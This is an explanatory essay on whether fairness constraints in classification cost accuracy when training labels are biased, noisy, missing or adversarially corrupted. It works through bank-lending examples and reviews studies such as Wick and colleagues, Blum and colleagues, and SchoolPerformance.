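These calculations require everyone's true probability. The method that Sharma and colleagues published in November 2026 needs only a sample of these probabilities, which they call soft labels, and the group of each person in the sample. It doesn't use the features or train a classifier. They use one part of the sample to estimate the groups' shares and cut-offs for a given λ, and the other part to estimate the error and the gap between groups at those cut-offs. Repeating this for different values of λ traces the curve from no constraint to exact fairness.

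They tested the method on simulated data with known probabilities, on photographs with soft labels averaged from several people's judgements, and on the Adult dataset. On all three, the estimated curve showed a lower error at each level of fairness than most existing training algorithms achieved. The exception was a method that computes a different lower bound, which may be lower than any classifier can reach. Several of the algorithms missed the Bayes optimal error even without the fairness constraint, so the gap between their constrained and unconstrained models is a poor estimate of the accuracy that must be lost.

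A precise cut-off is harder to guarantee for small groups. For demographic parity at a fixed λ, the sample size needed for that guarantee is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the group's share of the population, so a group that is 10% of the population needs a sample 16 times as large as a group that is 20%.

The more serious limitation for a bank with bad records is that the guarantees assume the soft labels are correct. On Adult, Sharma and colleagues took the soft labels from a logistic regression trained on the recorded labels, so any bias in the records would carry over to them. For the original bank, the method would show equal opportunity lowering accuracy by about three points, the same false loss that the bank would find by testing on its own records.

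### When label errors reach the constraint

Suppose now that the groups are alike and only the labels are wrong. Let group B have base rate b, and let the classifier approve a share t of its real repayers and f of its real defaulters. The officers record a share ε₁ of repayers as defaulters and a share ε₀ of defaulters as repayers, regardless of what is in the files. The people recorded as repayers then consist of

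- real repayers, b(1 − ε₁), of whom the classifier approves a share t, and
- real defaulters, (1 − b)ε₀, of whom it approves a share f.

If w is the share of recorded repayers who are really defaulters, then

measured true positive rate = (1 − w)t + wf, where w = (1 − b)ε₀ / [b(1 − ε₁) + (1 − b)ε₀].

When the officers only mislabel repayers, ε₀ is zero, so w is zero and the measured rate equals t, as in the recovery proof. When they mislabel 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters, and half the group would repay, w is 30%. A rule that approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters then has a measured true positive rate of 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%.

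*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) uses the term one-sided noise for errors in a single direction. The direction matters for equal opportunity. Recording defaulters as repayers is also one-sided, but it makes w positive and distorts the constraint, as it did for the bank whose officers made this mistake.

In the original bank example, the errors go both ways. With 30% of group B's labels flipped, the records list 31 repayers and 19 defaulters among the group's 50 strong files, and the reverse among its weak files. Unconstrained ERM still finds the correct rule. Equal opportunity excludes that rule because, according to these records, the rule approves 80% of repayers in group A and 62% in group B.

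| | Errors on the 300 records | Errors on the 300 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 78 | 60 |
| Equal opportunity, a separate rule for each group | 84 | 74 |
| Equal opportunity, one rule for both groups | 150 | 150 |

With separate rules, ERM equalises the measured rates with the lowest training error by approving almost half of group B's weak files at random, and most of those applicants will default. The harm falls on group B's decisions because group B is smaller. If the sizes were reversed, ERM would leave group B's decisions unchanged and refuse between a fifth and a quarter of group A's strong files, so the group with correct labels would lose loans because of errors in the other group's records.

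If the bank uses one rule for both groups, equal measured rates require t = (1 − w)t + wf, so t = f. The bank then has to approve repayers and defaulters at the same rate. Wang, Liu and Levy prove this in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2021) for two identical groups, one with clean labels and the other with label error rates that are equal in both directions. The algebra is the same as in van Rooyen's example, where the noise was in the evidence rather than the labels.

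In another of their examples, a quarter of the labels in a group of 600 are wrong, and all the labels in a group of 400 are right. Without a constraint, the best shared rule makes 100 true errors, all in the mislabelled group. With an equal opportunity constraint, it makes 300, and the extra 200 are all in the clean group. The measured true positive rates are both 50%, but the real rates are 50% in the clean group and 67% in the other, so the constraint reduces accuracy without achieving equality.

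### The Adult test

Wang and colleagues also flipped 30% of the women's labels in Adult and left the men's unchanged. They trained one classifier without a constraint and one constrained to have equal true positive rates.

| | Women, no constraint | Women, constrained | Men, no constraint | Men, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 97.1% | 96.4% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| False positive rate | 53.4% | 78.1% | 46.8% | 84.3% |
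| Accuracy | 91.6% | 88.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% |

The men's accuracy fell by more than seven points although all their labels were correct. The rates and accuracies are consistent only if the positive label means the *lower* income, which about 69% of the men and 89% of the women have. The constrained classifier predicted the lower income for nearly everyone. Among women, it was slightly less accurate than a rule that predicts the lower income for all of them.

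The size of the loss is harder to attribute to the label noise. Because 89% of the women are positive, only about 5% of their recorded positives are really negatives, even after 30% of the labels have flipped. By the formula above, this lowers the unconstrained classifier's measured rate for women by about two points, from 97% to 95%, which brings it closer to the men's 92%. That distortion seems too small to explain a near collapse. Men and women in Adult also differ in base rates, and the algorithm that enforces the constraint may have overshot. A third classifier, trained with the constraint on clean labels, would have helped separate these causes.

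### Correcting the constraint

Wang and colleagues recommend estimating the error rates for each group and correcting both the training loss and the constraint. Their correction to the loss is a standard one, but their formula for the constraint is wrong under their own model of the noise. It assumes that among people with the same recorded label, the classifier approves real repayers and real defaulters equally often. A useful classifier doesn't. In the bank example, where the true rate is 80% and the measured rate 62%, their formula gives 55%, which moves the estimate in the wrong direction. The correct version is

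t = [(1 − v) × measured true positive rate − w × measured false positive rate] / (1 − w − v),

where v is the share of recorded defaulters who are really repayers. With w = v = 0.3 and a measured false positive rate of 38%, this gives 80%.

The mistake also affects their statement that equalized odds still holds under label noise when every group has the same error rates. The groups also need the same w and v, which generally requires equal base rates. The mistake does not affect the result that a shared rule becomes uninformative. In their experiments, the corrected methods usually produced fairer and more accurate classifiers than training directly on the noisy labels, perhaps because of the corrected loss. *GFLC* (2025) lists later methods, some of which let the error rate depend on a person's features.

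Errors that depend on the bank's own decisions can distort the constraint even if they only turn repayers into defaulters. A lender observes whether someone repays only after approving them, and may fill in the missing outcomes with predictions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the measured true positive rate is then the real one multiplied by

κ = real repayers / (observed and predicted repayers).

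Suppose group B has 50 people who would repay and the lender approves 40 of them. If the lender predicts that everyone it refused would have defaulted, κ is 50/40 and the measured rate is 100% instead of the true 80%. If its predictions about group A are right, equal opportunity will push it to be stricter with group B. The recovery proof relied on the recorded repayers being a random sample of the real repayers. Here they no longer are, although none of them is a defaulter.

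### Forged records

Someone might also corrupt the data deliberately. In the malicious noise model, each record has probability α of being exposed to an adversary, who can replace the exposed records with anything. The adversary knows the true distribution, the learning algorithm and all the other records. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee the best available combination of accuracy and fairness against this adversary, however much data it has.

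The proof constructs two worlds that produce the same records. Take 1,000 genuine records and 50 forged ones. The genuine records include 875 repayers from the majority and 75 defaulters from the minority, and these are the same in both worlds. The remaining 50 genuine records belong to two rare types of applicant, and the forged records are chosen to hide the difference between the worlds:

| | World 1, genuine | World 1, forged | World 2, genuine | World 2, forged |
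|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rare type | 25 minority repayers | 25 majority defaulters | 25 majority defaulters | 25 minority repayers |
| Second rare type | 25 majority defaulters | 25 minority repayers | 25 minority repayers | 25 majority defaulters |

The learner must choose between two classifiers, one approving the first rare type and the other approving the second. One is right in World 1 and the other in World 2, but the combined records are identical in both worlds, so any learner will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them. The wrong choice misclassifies all 50 genuine applicants of the rare types, an error of 5%. It also widens the gap in approval rates from 72 points to 100.

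In general, the adversary can force an excess error of about α and an excess gap in approval rates of about α/(2P), where P is the minority's share and both α and P are small. For equal opportunity, P is the share of all people who belong to the minority and have a positive label. Kearns and Li had already proved the limit on accuracy for learning without fairness constraints. Konstantinov and Lampert show that the adversary can also reduce fairness at the same time, and by much more when the minority is small. They also prove that the adversary can make the classifier unfair while leaving it as accurate as possible, so a test of accuracy would not reveal the attack.

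The theorem applies to only some sets of classifiers. In the example, a classifier that could use group membership would approve the minority members of both rare types, refuse the majority members, and be right in both worlds.

### How much each criterion can lose

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, let the learner use a separate rule for each group and make some decisions at random. The learner must satisfy the constraint exactly on the corrupted data. They compare its true accuracy with that of the best fair classifier on the true distribution, again with unlimited data. (They describe Konstantinov and Lampert's result as a constant loss of accuracy, but in the theorems themselves the accuracy loss is of order α. It is the unfairness that can stay large when the minority is about as rare as the forged records.)

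We can illustrate their rates with 10,000 genuine applicants and 100 forged records, so α is about 1%. Half of each group would repay, and some rule predicts repayment perfectly. In the first attack, group B has 1,000 members, and the adversary adds 100 fake repayers to B, with files that look like defaulters'. In the second, group B has 100 members, and the adversary adds a copy of each with the opposite label. The last two columns give the loss in true accuracy.

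| Constraint | Greatest possible loss, up to a constant factor | Fake repayers, group B is 10% | Contradictory copies, group B is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | α | 0 | at most 1 point |
| Demographic parity | α | 0.4 points | at most 1 point |
| Equal opportunity | √α | 5 points | 0.5 points |
| Equalized odds | does not shrink with α | 7.5 points | about 50 points |

Demographic parity is robust because two effects of group size cancel out. The adversary can distort a small group's approval rate more easily, but the learner can restore the rate by changing very few decisions. After the first attack, the perfect rule appears to approve 45% of group B, and approving one in twelve of the apparent defaulters brings the rate back to 50%.

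Equal opportunity is harder to repair. The perfect rule now appears to approve only 500 of group B's 600 repayers. The 100 it appears to miss are forged records, mixed in with 500 real defaulters whose files look the same, and Blum and colleagues describe them as very hard to pick out. The learner can approve everyone in group B, which lowers accuracy by at most group B's share of the population, or it can lower group A's true positive rate to match, which lowers accuracy by roughly α divided by that share. The smaller of these two losses is largest when group B's share is about √α, which is where the rate comes from. At α = 1%, that share is about 10%.

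Under equalized odds, the learner can't avoid the problem by approving everyone in group B, because that would also raise the group's false positive rate. The second attack removes all the information from group B's records, so every rule for group B has equal true and false positive rates. The learner must then use a rule with equal true and false positive rates for group A too, even though group A's 9,900 records are perfect.

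Requiring calibrated scores lowers accuracy by only about α, provided the learner can choose the set of possible scores after seeing the data. It can then give the two groups different scores, so bad records in one group do not affect the other. For yes-or-no decisions, the corresponding criterion is that the same share of approved people should repay in each group, and it is as fragile as equalized odds.

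This ranking differs from the one under missing data, where equalized odds recovered the best classifier and demographic parity excluded it. The difference comes from how the errors affect the measured true positive rate, not from how many there are. The officers' errors leave that rate intact, so equal opportunity would have led the original bank to the right rule even with 99% of group B's repayers mislabelled, about a sixth of all its records. The adversary places fake repayers where they distort the rate most, a targeted version of recording defaulters as repayers, so forging 1% of the records in the table lowers true accuracy by five points.

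The malicious rates are for the worst distribution and the worst attack, so they don't predict the effect of careless record-keeping. Real errors probably fall between the two models, since a loan officer's mistakes may well depend on the file without being designed to defeat an algorithm. Blum and colleagues suggest studying an adversary of intermediate strength, such as one limited to Massart noise.

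## What tests against unbiased labels show

Researchers usually measure how a fairness constraint affects accuracy by holding back some of their records and testing on those. If the records are biased, this test counts a prediction that corrects a biased label as an error. In the bank example, it would make equal opportunity look harmful, although the constraint cut the true number of errors by a third. A classifier that predicted every repayment correctly would appear to make 25 errors, one for each group B repayer whom the loan officers had mislabelled. Testing on more records with the same bias would only make the bank more confident in the wrong ranking of classifiers.

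This problem affects most of the published evidence. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested fairness methods on one dataset at a time, usually COMPAS, Adult or German Credit. *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2026) reviewed nine earlier comparisons of such methods and found that seven used biased data for both training and testing. According to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), researchers commonly acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. The results described earlier for COMPAS under subpopulation shift and for Adult with corrected baselines also relied on recorded labels, so they cannot show how well a constraint works when labels are wrong.

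A better test needs two labels for each person, a recorded one for training and a correct one for scoring. The studies below differ mainly in the source of the correct label.

### Scoring the same classifiers twice

Wick and colleagues simulated the difference between biased and unbiased labels. In some experiments they generated all the data from scratch. In others they took the COMPAS records, treated the recorded reoffending labels as correct, and made a biased copy of them. They trained classifiers on the biased labels and scored each one against both the biased and the unbiased labels.

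Their own method adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

weight × (average predicted probability in one group − average in the other)².

If the averages are 60% and 40%, the squared difference is 0.04, and at parity it is zero. The penalty uses predictions but no labels, so they could compute it on a large set of unlabelled people. They compared this method with three others: the same penalty applied to the training data, a reweighting method, and ordinary training. They scored the classifiers with F1, which accounts for both missed positives and false alarms, and averaged the scores over ten datasets or ten random splits.

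On COMPAS, with the label bias parameter set to 0.25, the fairer classifiers were less accurate when scored against the biased labels but more accurate when scored against the labels treated as correct. The advantage of the fair methods grew as the label bias increased.

These experiments assume equality between the groups. In the data generated from scratch, both the correct labels and the other features are independent of group membership, so withholding group membership from the classifier would equalise approval rates without any fairness constraint. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a similar finding from a simulated lender with biased repayment labels. Of the remedies tested, only two reduced the effect of the bias: leaving out group membership, and adjusting decisions after training to meet demographic parity.

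In COMPAS the recorded reoffending rates differ between groups, so Wick and colleagues subsampled the test data to make them equal. They concede that assuming the true labels are fair and then finding that fairness helps can look circular. They answer that a classifier that guesses at random also satisfies parity, so the assumption makes a gain in accuracy possible but doesn't guarantee it. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but a bank still can't use the experiment to find out whether its own groups are equal.

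Another version of the test kept the unequal COMPAS rates. The fairness methods lowered accuracy on the correct labels when there was little label bias, but raised it once the bias passed a certain level. The earlier calculation with repayment rates showed the same pattern. Forcing two groups to be equal improves accuracy once the distortion in the records exceeds the real difference between them.

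### Mislabelled records and missing records

In a second experiment, Wick and colleagues fixed label bias at 20% and also made positive examples from the protected group scarcer in the training data. The methods that enforced parity on the training data overcompensated and disadvantaged the other group. The penalty on unlabelled data, which came from the full population, kept the groups' selection rates nearly equal no matter how many examples were missing. It also beat ordinary training on both sets of labels.

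*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023) explains the difference mathematically. Mislabelling leaves a classifier's approval rates unchanged, but missing records distort them, so a learner that enforces parity on the remaining records overshoots. This result agrees with the earlier correction to Blum and Stangl's claim about demographic parity.

The example with 720 people, where two thirds of group B's positives are missing, shows the size of the effect:

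| Where the learner enforces parity | Group B approved, whole population | Errors on the 720 people |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0% | 270 |
| On the surviving records | 57% | 244 |
| On all applicants' files | 50% | 240 |

On the surviving records, the best rule approves 50 of group B's 120 people. The learner must approve 60 to match group A's rate, so it approves ten more from the negative region. In the full population, this raises group B's approval rate to 57% but adds only about four errors. Enforcing parity on the surviving records is still much better here than using no constraint.

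Favier and colleagues ran simulations in which group and label were independent and the features depended on both. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a classifier so that a second model cannot predict a person's group from its output, performed best under label bias but did poorly when records were missing. Their evidence on reweighting is weaker. They show that a standard reweighting method reverses missing-data bias in theory, but it performed poorly against that bias in their simulations. They suspect this was due to the type of model they used. They also describe the reweighted classifier in Wick and colleagues' experiment inconsistently, first saying that it overshot when records were missing and later that it successfully addressed that problem. Wick and colleagues report that it overshot.

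A more useful result is a way to check the assumption of equal base rates against the records. Favier and colleagues give a toy dataset of job candidates with three levels of degree:

| | Bachelor's | Master's | Doctorate | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a positive label | 0 of 10 | 24 of 32 | 21 of 21 | 45 of 63 |
| Women with a positive label | 0 of 20 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 9 | 10 of 37 |

Suppose label errors occur at random within each group and label, and that these proportions are exact. All the men with doctorates have positive labels, so no qualified men can have lost theirs. None of the men with bachelor's degrees have positive labels, so no unqualified men can have gained one. The men's true base rate must then be 45/63, or 71%. Among women with doctorates, two thirds have positive labels, so at most a third of qualified women can have lost theirs. The women's true base rate is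 therefore at most 15/37, or 41%, so label bias of this kind cannot account for the whole gap between the groups.

The bank's records pass the same check, which can sometimes refute equal base rates but can't establish them. Group B's recorded repayment rates of 40% for strong files and 10% for weak ones are compatible with any true base rate from about 17% to 62.5%. That range includes both the true 50% and the recorded 25%, which would be correct if the officers had made no mistakes.

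Legast and colleagues made the simulated bias more realistic. They began with real datasets that show little discrimination and include a numerical score, such as an exam grade, from which the label follows. For members of the disadvantaged group, they computed

biased score = score − β × (half the range of scores) + random noise,

and then applied the usual pass mark. If an exam runs from 0 to 20 with a pass mark of 10, β = 0.2 takes off two points. Leaving the noise aside, students who scored 10 or 11 become recorded failures, and everyone with 12 or more keeps a pass.

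These errors break the recovery theorem's assumption that the recorded positives are a random sample of the true ones, because the borderline cases are missing. The remaining positives are easier to classify correctly, so a good classifier's measured true positive rate for the group will probably be too high. Even so, Legast and colleagues found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy when they scored models on the unbiased data. They also found that how well a fairness method worked depended on the type of bias, which fits the theory.

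### Exam results and people's guesses

In all of these experiments, researchers added the bias to the data themselves. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, objects that random relabelling ignores how discrimination depends on a person's other characteristics. Developers may also build the same assumptions into both their simulated data and their method. Lenders, quoting an earlier author, calls this "making up the data to suit the algorithm".

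As an alternative, Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, used an existing dataset about real high school students, with details of their free time, study habits and exam grades. They treated passing or failing the exam as the fair label because every student had the chance to show what they could do, which rejected job applicants never get. They then asked other people to predict the students' grades from limited information. They expected bias against boys, because of stereotypes of them as lazy or immature, and a pilot study confirmed it. They converted the predictions to pass or fail and used these as the biased labels.

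The resulting dataset, SchoolPerformance, has 856 students and 20 features. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used it to compare ten fairness methods, each at several strengths. They trained small neural networks on people's predictions and averaged the results over five random splits. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the predictions but more accurate when measured against the exam results. This is the best evidence so far that the reversal in Wick and colleagues' simulations can happen with real outcomes and human prejudice.

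Defrance and colleagues also found that the methods with the better trade-off on the biased labels did worse on the exam results. This does not fit well with the recovery theorem, in which the fair classifier that agrees best with the biased labels is also the best one on the true distribution. If the theorem described these data, a method that met the constraint and kept more of its accuracy on the biased labels should generally have done well on the exam results.

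This has at least two possible explanations. First, the comparison covers models at many levels of fairness, and one that stops short of parity can score well on biased labels because it has corrected less. Second, the people making predictions also made mistakes that depended on what they read about each student, which violates the theorem's assumptions. A model that copied their judgements closely while equalising the overall rates would keep many of those mistakes.

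*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) tested a different remedy on the same students, a method that explicitly models how the labels became biased and so is an attempt to repair the objective. Its F1 score on the exam results was higher than those of the fairness methods it was compared with, although those methods wrongly appeared better when scored against the biased labels. The method still fell further short of the ideal on these students than on simulated data, probably because people's predictions contained other biases that the model left out.

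According to *ProbLog4Fairness*, the researchers primed the people who made the predictions in SchoolPerformance, so the bias is human, but the predictions weren't real decisions. Defrance and colleagues accept that the exam results are only less biased, and that datasets with two sets of labels are rare and often small. SchoolPerformance is too small to measure modest gains. If the researchers tested on a fifth of the students, and two classifiers disagreed about one student in ten, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Averaging over several splits helps less than it seems to, because the splits reuse the same students.

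### Mortgages in an imagined fair world

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, had no second set of labels for their real data, so they constructed one. They define a fair world as one in which race or gender has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through features such as income or debt. To approximate it, they replace the values of such features for each member of the disadvantaged group with the values at the same rank in the other group. For example, a Black applicant at the 30th percentile of debt ratio among Black applicants gets the 30th-percentile debt ratio among white applicants. They adjust the outcome in a similar way.

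They first tried this in 25 simulated credit datasets, where they knew the fair world because they had generated it. They trained models on the unfair data with increasingly strong demographic parity penalties. As the penalty increased, accuracy, measured by AUC, fell on test data from the unfair world but rose on test data from the fair one. It also rose on test data that they had adjusted with either of two versions of their method.

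They then used 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, where lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. Stronger penalties again lowered AUC on the original data and raised it on the adjusted data, by small amounts in both cases. They also trained models directly on adjusted data, without a penalty:

| Training and test data | Similarity of approval rates (1 = equal) | AUC |
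|---|---|---|
| Original mortgages | 0.809 | 0.716 |
| Adjusted, first method | 0.989 | 0.712 |
| Adjusted, second method | 0.994 | 0.713 |

The mortgage result is weak evidence for a constraint because the labels treated as correct were adjusted in a way that makes them satisfy parity. Models that predict equal approval rates will tend to score better on a test set altered to have equal approval rates. Relabelling about 840 randomly chosen refused Black applicants as approved would also equalise the rates and probably produce a similar rising curve, without identifying anyone the lenders had treated unfairly.

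The outcome is also whether a lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. Even with repayment data, the imagined world would be the wrong test for a lender who cares only about accuracy. If past discrimination has left someone with more debt and that debt makes default more likely, the lender faces that higher risk in the actual world. Leininger and colleagues openly give normative reasons for removing that difference, but these don't concern accuracy.

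### Property taxes and sale prices

US property tax assessments can be checked against actual sale prices, so researchers don't have to construct a test. A local assessor estimates each home's value, the owner pays tax on that estimate, and some homes later sell. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* compares estimates with prices for 26 million sales between 2018 and 2023, in 2,844 of 3,007 US counties.

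Here fairness means that owners pay tax in proportion to what their homes are worth. In 98% of counties, owners of cheaper homes were taxed on a larger share of their home's value. Much of this happens because assessors have too little information. Suppose an assessor can't distinguish a $100,000 house from a $300,000 one and values both at $200,000. With a 1% tax, each owner pays $2,000, which is 2% of the cheaper home's value and 0.67% of the more expensive one's. Better information might give estimates of $130,000 and $270,000. Both estimates are more accurate, and the tax falls to 1.3% of the cheaper home's value and rises to 0.9% of the more expensive one's.

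The researchers tested this by building models for each county and scoring them on the most recent year of sales. In one experiment, they compared a linear model that used three facts about each property with a similar model that used up to twelve more. In another, they added neighbourhood census data, such as income and education but not race, to the assessors' existing estimates.

| Information added | Counties tested | Significant change in both measures | Both improved | One improved, one worsened |
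|---|---|---|---|---|
| More facts about the property | 2,059 | 908 | 907 | 1 |
| Neighbourhood census data | 1,619 | 238 | 229 | 9 |

In most counties, at least one measure did not change significantly, but when both did, they nearly always improved together. Correcting only the overvalued expensive homes, however, would make assessments more accurate and the tax less fair, and appeals can have that effect. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth.

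None of these gains came from a fairness constraint. The models were both trained and tested on sale prices, so corrupted labels didn't mislead the training. The counties were like a bank that learns more about its applicants, which lowers the error of the best possible rule. This is good evidence that real institutions can often become fairer and more accurate at the same time, and that the trade-off matters less while their models are poor. It doesn't show that a county with a fixed set of facts would gain accuracy by imposing a constraint.

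Sale prices are also an imperfect standard. The paper cites evidence that appraisers value homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods up to 23% below comparable homes elsewhere. A model that predicted prices perfectly would reproduce whatever part of that gap is due to prejudice. Homes that sell may also differ from those that don't. When the researchers adjusted for this in ten counties, only one of the estimated changes reversed direction.

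### The test that is still missing

Most of this evidence depends on correct labels or biases that researchers created themselves:

| | Source of the correct labels | Source of the bias in training | Tested a constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wick and colleagues | Simulation, or COMPAS labels assumed correct | Added by the researchers | Yes |
| Favier and colleagues | Simulation | Added by the researchers | Yes |
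| Legast and colleagues | Real scores assumed fair | Added by the researchers | Yes, among other methods |
| Leininger and colleagues | Simulation, or an adjustment of real data | Simulation, or past lending decisions | Yes |
| Defrance and colleagues | Exam results | People's predictions, collected for research | Yes, among other methods |
| *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* | Sale prices | None added, since models learned from sale prices | No |

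Only the student data combine real outcomes, human bias and a test of constraints. The simulations establish that the mechanism works when its assumptions hold, and that scoring models against biased labels can hide its effect. They can't show how often real records meet those assumptions.

A lender could run a much stronger test. It would train its classifiers on past records, including any bias its officers had introduced, then lend to a random sample of new applicants and see who repaid. The sample would have to include people the lender would normally refuse, because otherwise it would learn the outcomes only for those its existing rules favour. The test would be expensive, since some of the extra borrowers would default.

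Before seeing any outcomes, the lender would have to choose the fairness criterion and how strictly to enforce it. Otherwise it could try many constraints and report the one that happened to do best. It would compare a model trained ordinarily, one trained under equal opportunity, and a reweighted one. Training a further model on part of the random sample would indicate how much the biased records had reduced accuracy. Repeating the comparison with progressively larger sets of past records would separate gains from reducing variance, which should shrink, from gains from correcting bias, which should remain. If the test included 10,000 borrowers and two classifiers disagreed on one in ten of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 0.3 percentage points.

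The lender could also ask its officers to judge everyone in the random sample, without using those judgements to decide the loans. Comparing the judgements with the outcomes would show whether officers wrongly reject group B's repayers at the same rate regardless of what is in their files, as the theorem requires. *Fairness On The Ground* proposes a suitable tool, signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone tells two things apart from how much evidence they need before saying yes. If the officers mainly rejected borderline repayers in group B, equal opportunity might still do better than ordinary training, but the recovery theorem would not explain why.

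## What accuracy alone can and cannot justify

Until a lender runs a test like the one just described, it has only its records as evidence. The recovery theorem describes what a constraint would do if those records had certain faults, but the lender often cannot determine from the records alone whether they have those faults.

### Two worlds with the same records

The original bank's records on group B list 20 repayers and 30 defaulters among applicants with strong files, and 5 repayers and 45 defaulters among those with weak files. In the example so far, loan officers produced these figures by marking half of the group's repayers as defaulters. But honest officers would have recorded the same figures if only 40% of group B's applicants with strong files and 10% of those with weak files had repaid.

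| | World 1: equal groups, biased labels | World 2: unequal groups, sound labels |
|---|---|---|
| Group B strong files that would repay | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Group B weak files that would repay | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| True errors on 300 applicants, unconstrained ERM | 90 | 65 |
| True errors on 300 applicants, equal opportunity | 60 | 75 |

The constraint removes 30 errors in World 1 and adds 10 in World 2. Neither a million more records in the same proportions nor a better algorithm would help the bank tell which world it is in, because the data would look the same in both.

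The bank therefore has to rely on its own belief about which world is real, though it doesn't have to be certain. If it cares only about the expected number of errors, and these are the only two possibilities, it should impose the constraint whenever it thinks World 1 has more than a one in four chance of being real.

In intermediate cases, the officers mislabelled some repayers and the groups also differ. On these records, equal opportunity always leads the bank to approve applicants with strong files in both groups. That is better than refusing everyone in group B as long as more than half of the group's applicants with strong files would really repay. This holds if the officers mislabelled more than a fifth of the group's repayers, in which case its true repayment rate is above about 31%, compared with 50% in group A. So the bank can expect a gain without believing that the groups are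 equal. The margin is this wide partly because the example has only two kinds of file. With finer grades, a wrong belief would change more decisions.

### Two worldviews

In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) named the beliefs behind these worlds. They distinguish the construct space, which holds the qualities a decision-maker wants to judge, from the observed space, which holds the measurements. For instance, a college might want to judge grit, but it sees a score on a grit survey.

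The worldview they call "what you see is what you get" is a belief about measurement. It holds that the distance between any two people in the observed space is close to their distance in the construct space, so applicants who are about equally able also look about equally able. "We're all equal" is a belief about people. It holds that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space. (Friedler and colleagues measure this by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance we would have to move the members of one group to make its distribution match the other's.)

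The two beliefs are compatible when the groups also look alike in the data. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that they contradict each other once the data show a gap. Both can also be false in intermediate cases, where a real difference exists but biased measurement widens it.

Friedler and colleagues prove that if the groups are equal in the construct space, a procedure that gives them equal outcomes is non-discriminatory, meaning it doesn't distort the relation between the groups. Under the assumption that "what you see is what you get", they regard the same procedure as unfair. They conclude that anyone who chooses a procedure must also choose a worldview. But their guarantee doesn't depend on accuracy, since a college that admitted everyone with an even application number would also be non-discriminatory in this sense.

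*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the worldview matters more than whether a criterion compares individuals or groups. Someone who thinks an exam underrates one group can build that belief equally well into a comparison of two candidates or into a group constraint. Reweighting and equal opportunity, discussed earlier, can likewise express the same belief about the bank's records.

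"We're all equal" can be a claim of fact or a moral stance. On the moral reading, the groups do differ, but for reasons outside their members' control, such as the quality of the local school, so the decision should ignore the difference. Friedler and colleagues treat the two readings as one axiom because the mathematics is the same for both. An argument from accuracy has to separate them, because only the factual reading gives a reason to expect fewer errors. A bank in World 2 that adopts the moral reading still makes 75 errors where it could have made 65.

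### What could decide between them

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) states that we typically cannot measure the true outcome, so we have to assume something about it. I think this is too pessimistic for lending, where a fairly small amount of outside evidence would be enough to tell which of the two worlds we are in.

The bank could audit its files. In World 1, 20 of the 30 strong files in group B that the officers marked as defaults belong to people who repaid. If the bank picked five of the 30 at random and traced the payments, it would have more than a 99% chance of finding at least one such mistake. In World 2, it would find none. The bank should also audit group A to check that the officers were accurate there.

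Later outcomes would also help distinguish World 1 from World 2. Suppose the bank lends to 20 new applicants from group B with strong files and records their payments by computer. The chance that 13 or more of them repay is about 97% in World 1 and 2% in World 2.

A third source is an independent measurement, such as another lender's files. In the student data, exam results were the independent measurement. Defrance and colleagues call for more datasets with two labels for each person.

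Crime is much harder, because nobody observes every offence. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, a draft paper by the legal scholar Cofone (2025), collects evidence that American arrest records are biased. A meta-analysis found that police are consistently more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. Some criminologists estimate that the likelihood is more than twice as high, while others put the gap between 9% and 22%. Convictions might serve as a second measurement, but Cofone expects them to be biased too. Wick and colleagues note that the COMPAS labels also cover only two years and rest on the assumption that no crime goes uncaught. From evidence like this, we can infer the direction of the bias with some confidence, but we can be much less sure of its size, which determines whether a constraint helps.

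### The charge of circularity

The suspicion of circularity that hung over Wick and colleagues' experiments extends to the recovery theorem, which also starts from a fair truth. The reviews of Wick and colleagues' paper that NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted it, released contain versions of this complaint. One referee called the assumption that the unlabelled data are fair a "critical limitation". Another thought it plain that fairness doesn't conflict with true accuracy when the truth is fair, and worried that the paper was attacking a straw man. (This referee later accepted that the field might be more confused about label bias than they had thought.)

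Wick and colleagues' reply was that even random guessing is fair, so a gain isn't guaranteed. The bank's rules bear this out. Four of the 16 satisfy equal opportunity:

| Rule for both groups | Errors on the records | True errors in World 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve strong files | 75 | 60 |
| Refuse everyone | 125 | 150 |
| Approve everyone | 175 | 150 |
| Approve weak files | 225 | 240 |

Unconstrained ERM makes 90 true errors, fewer than three of the four fair rules. The constraint narrows the choice to those four, and the learner must then use the corrupted records to find the right one. That this can work is a substantive result, but it has exceptions, such as when group B is too large or the officers make mistakes in both directions. In those cases, the constraint does harm even though the groups are equal.

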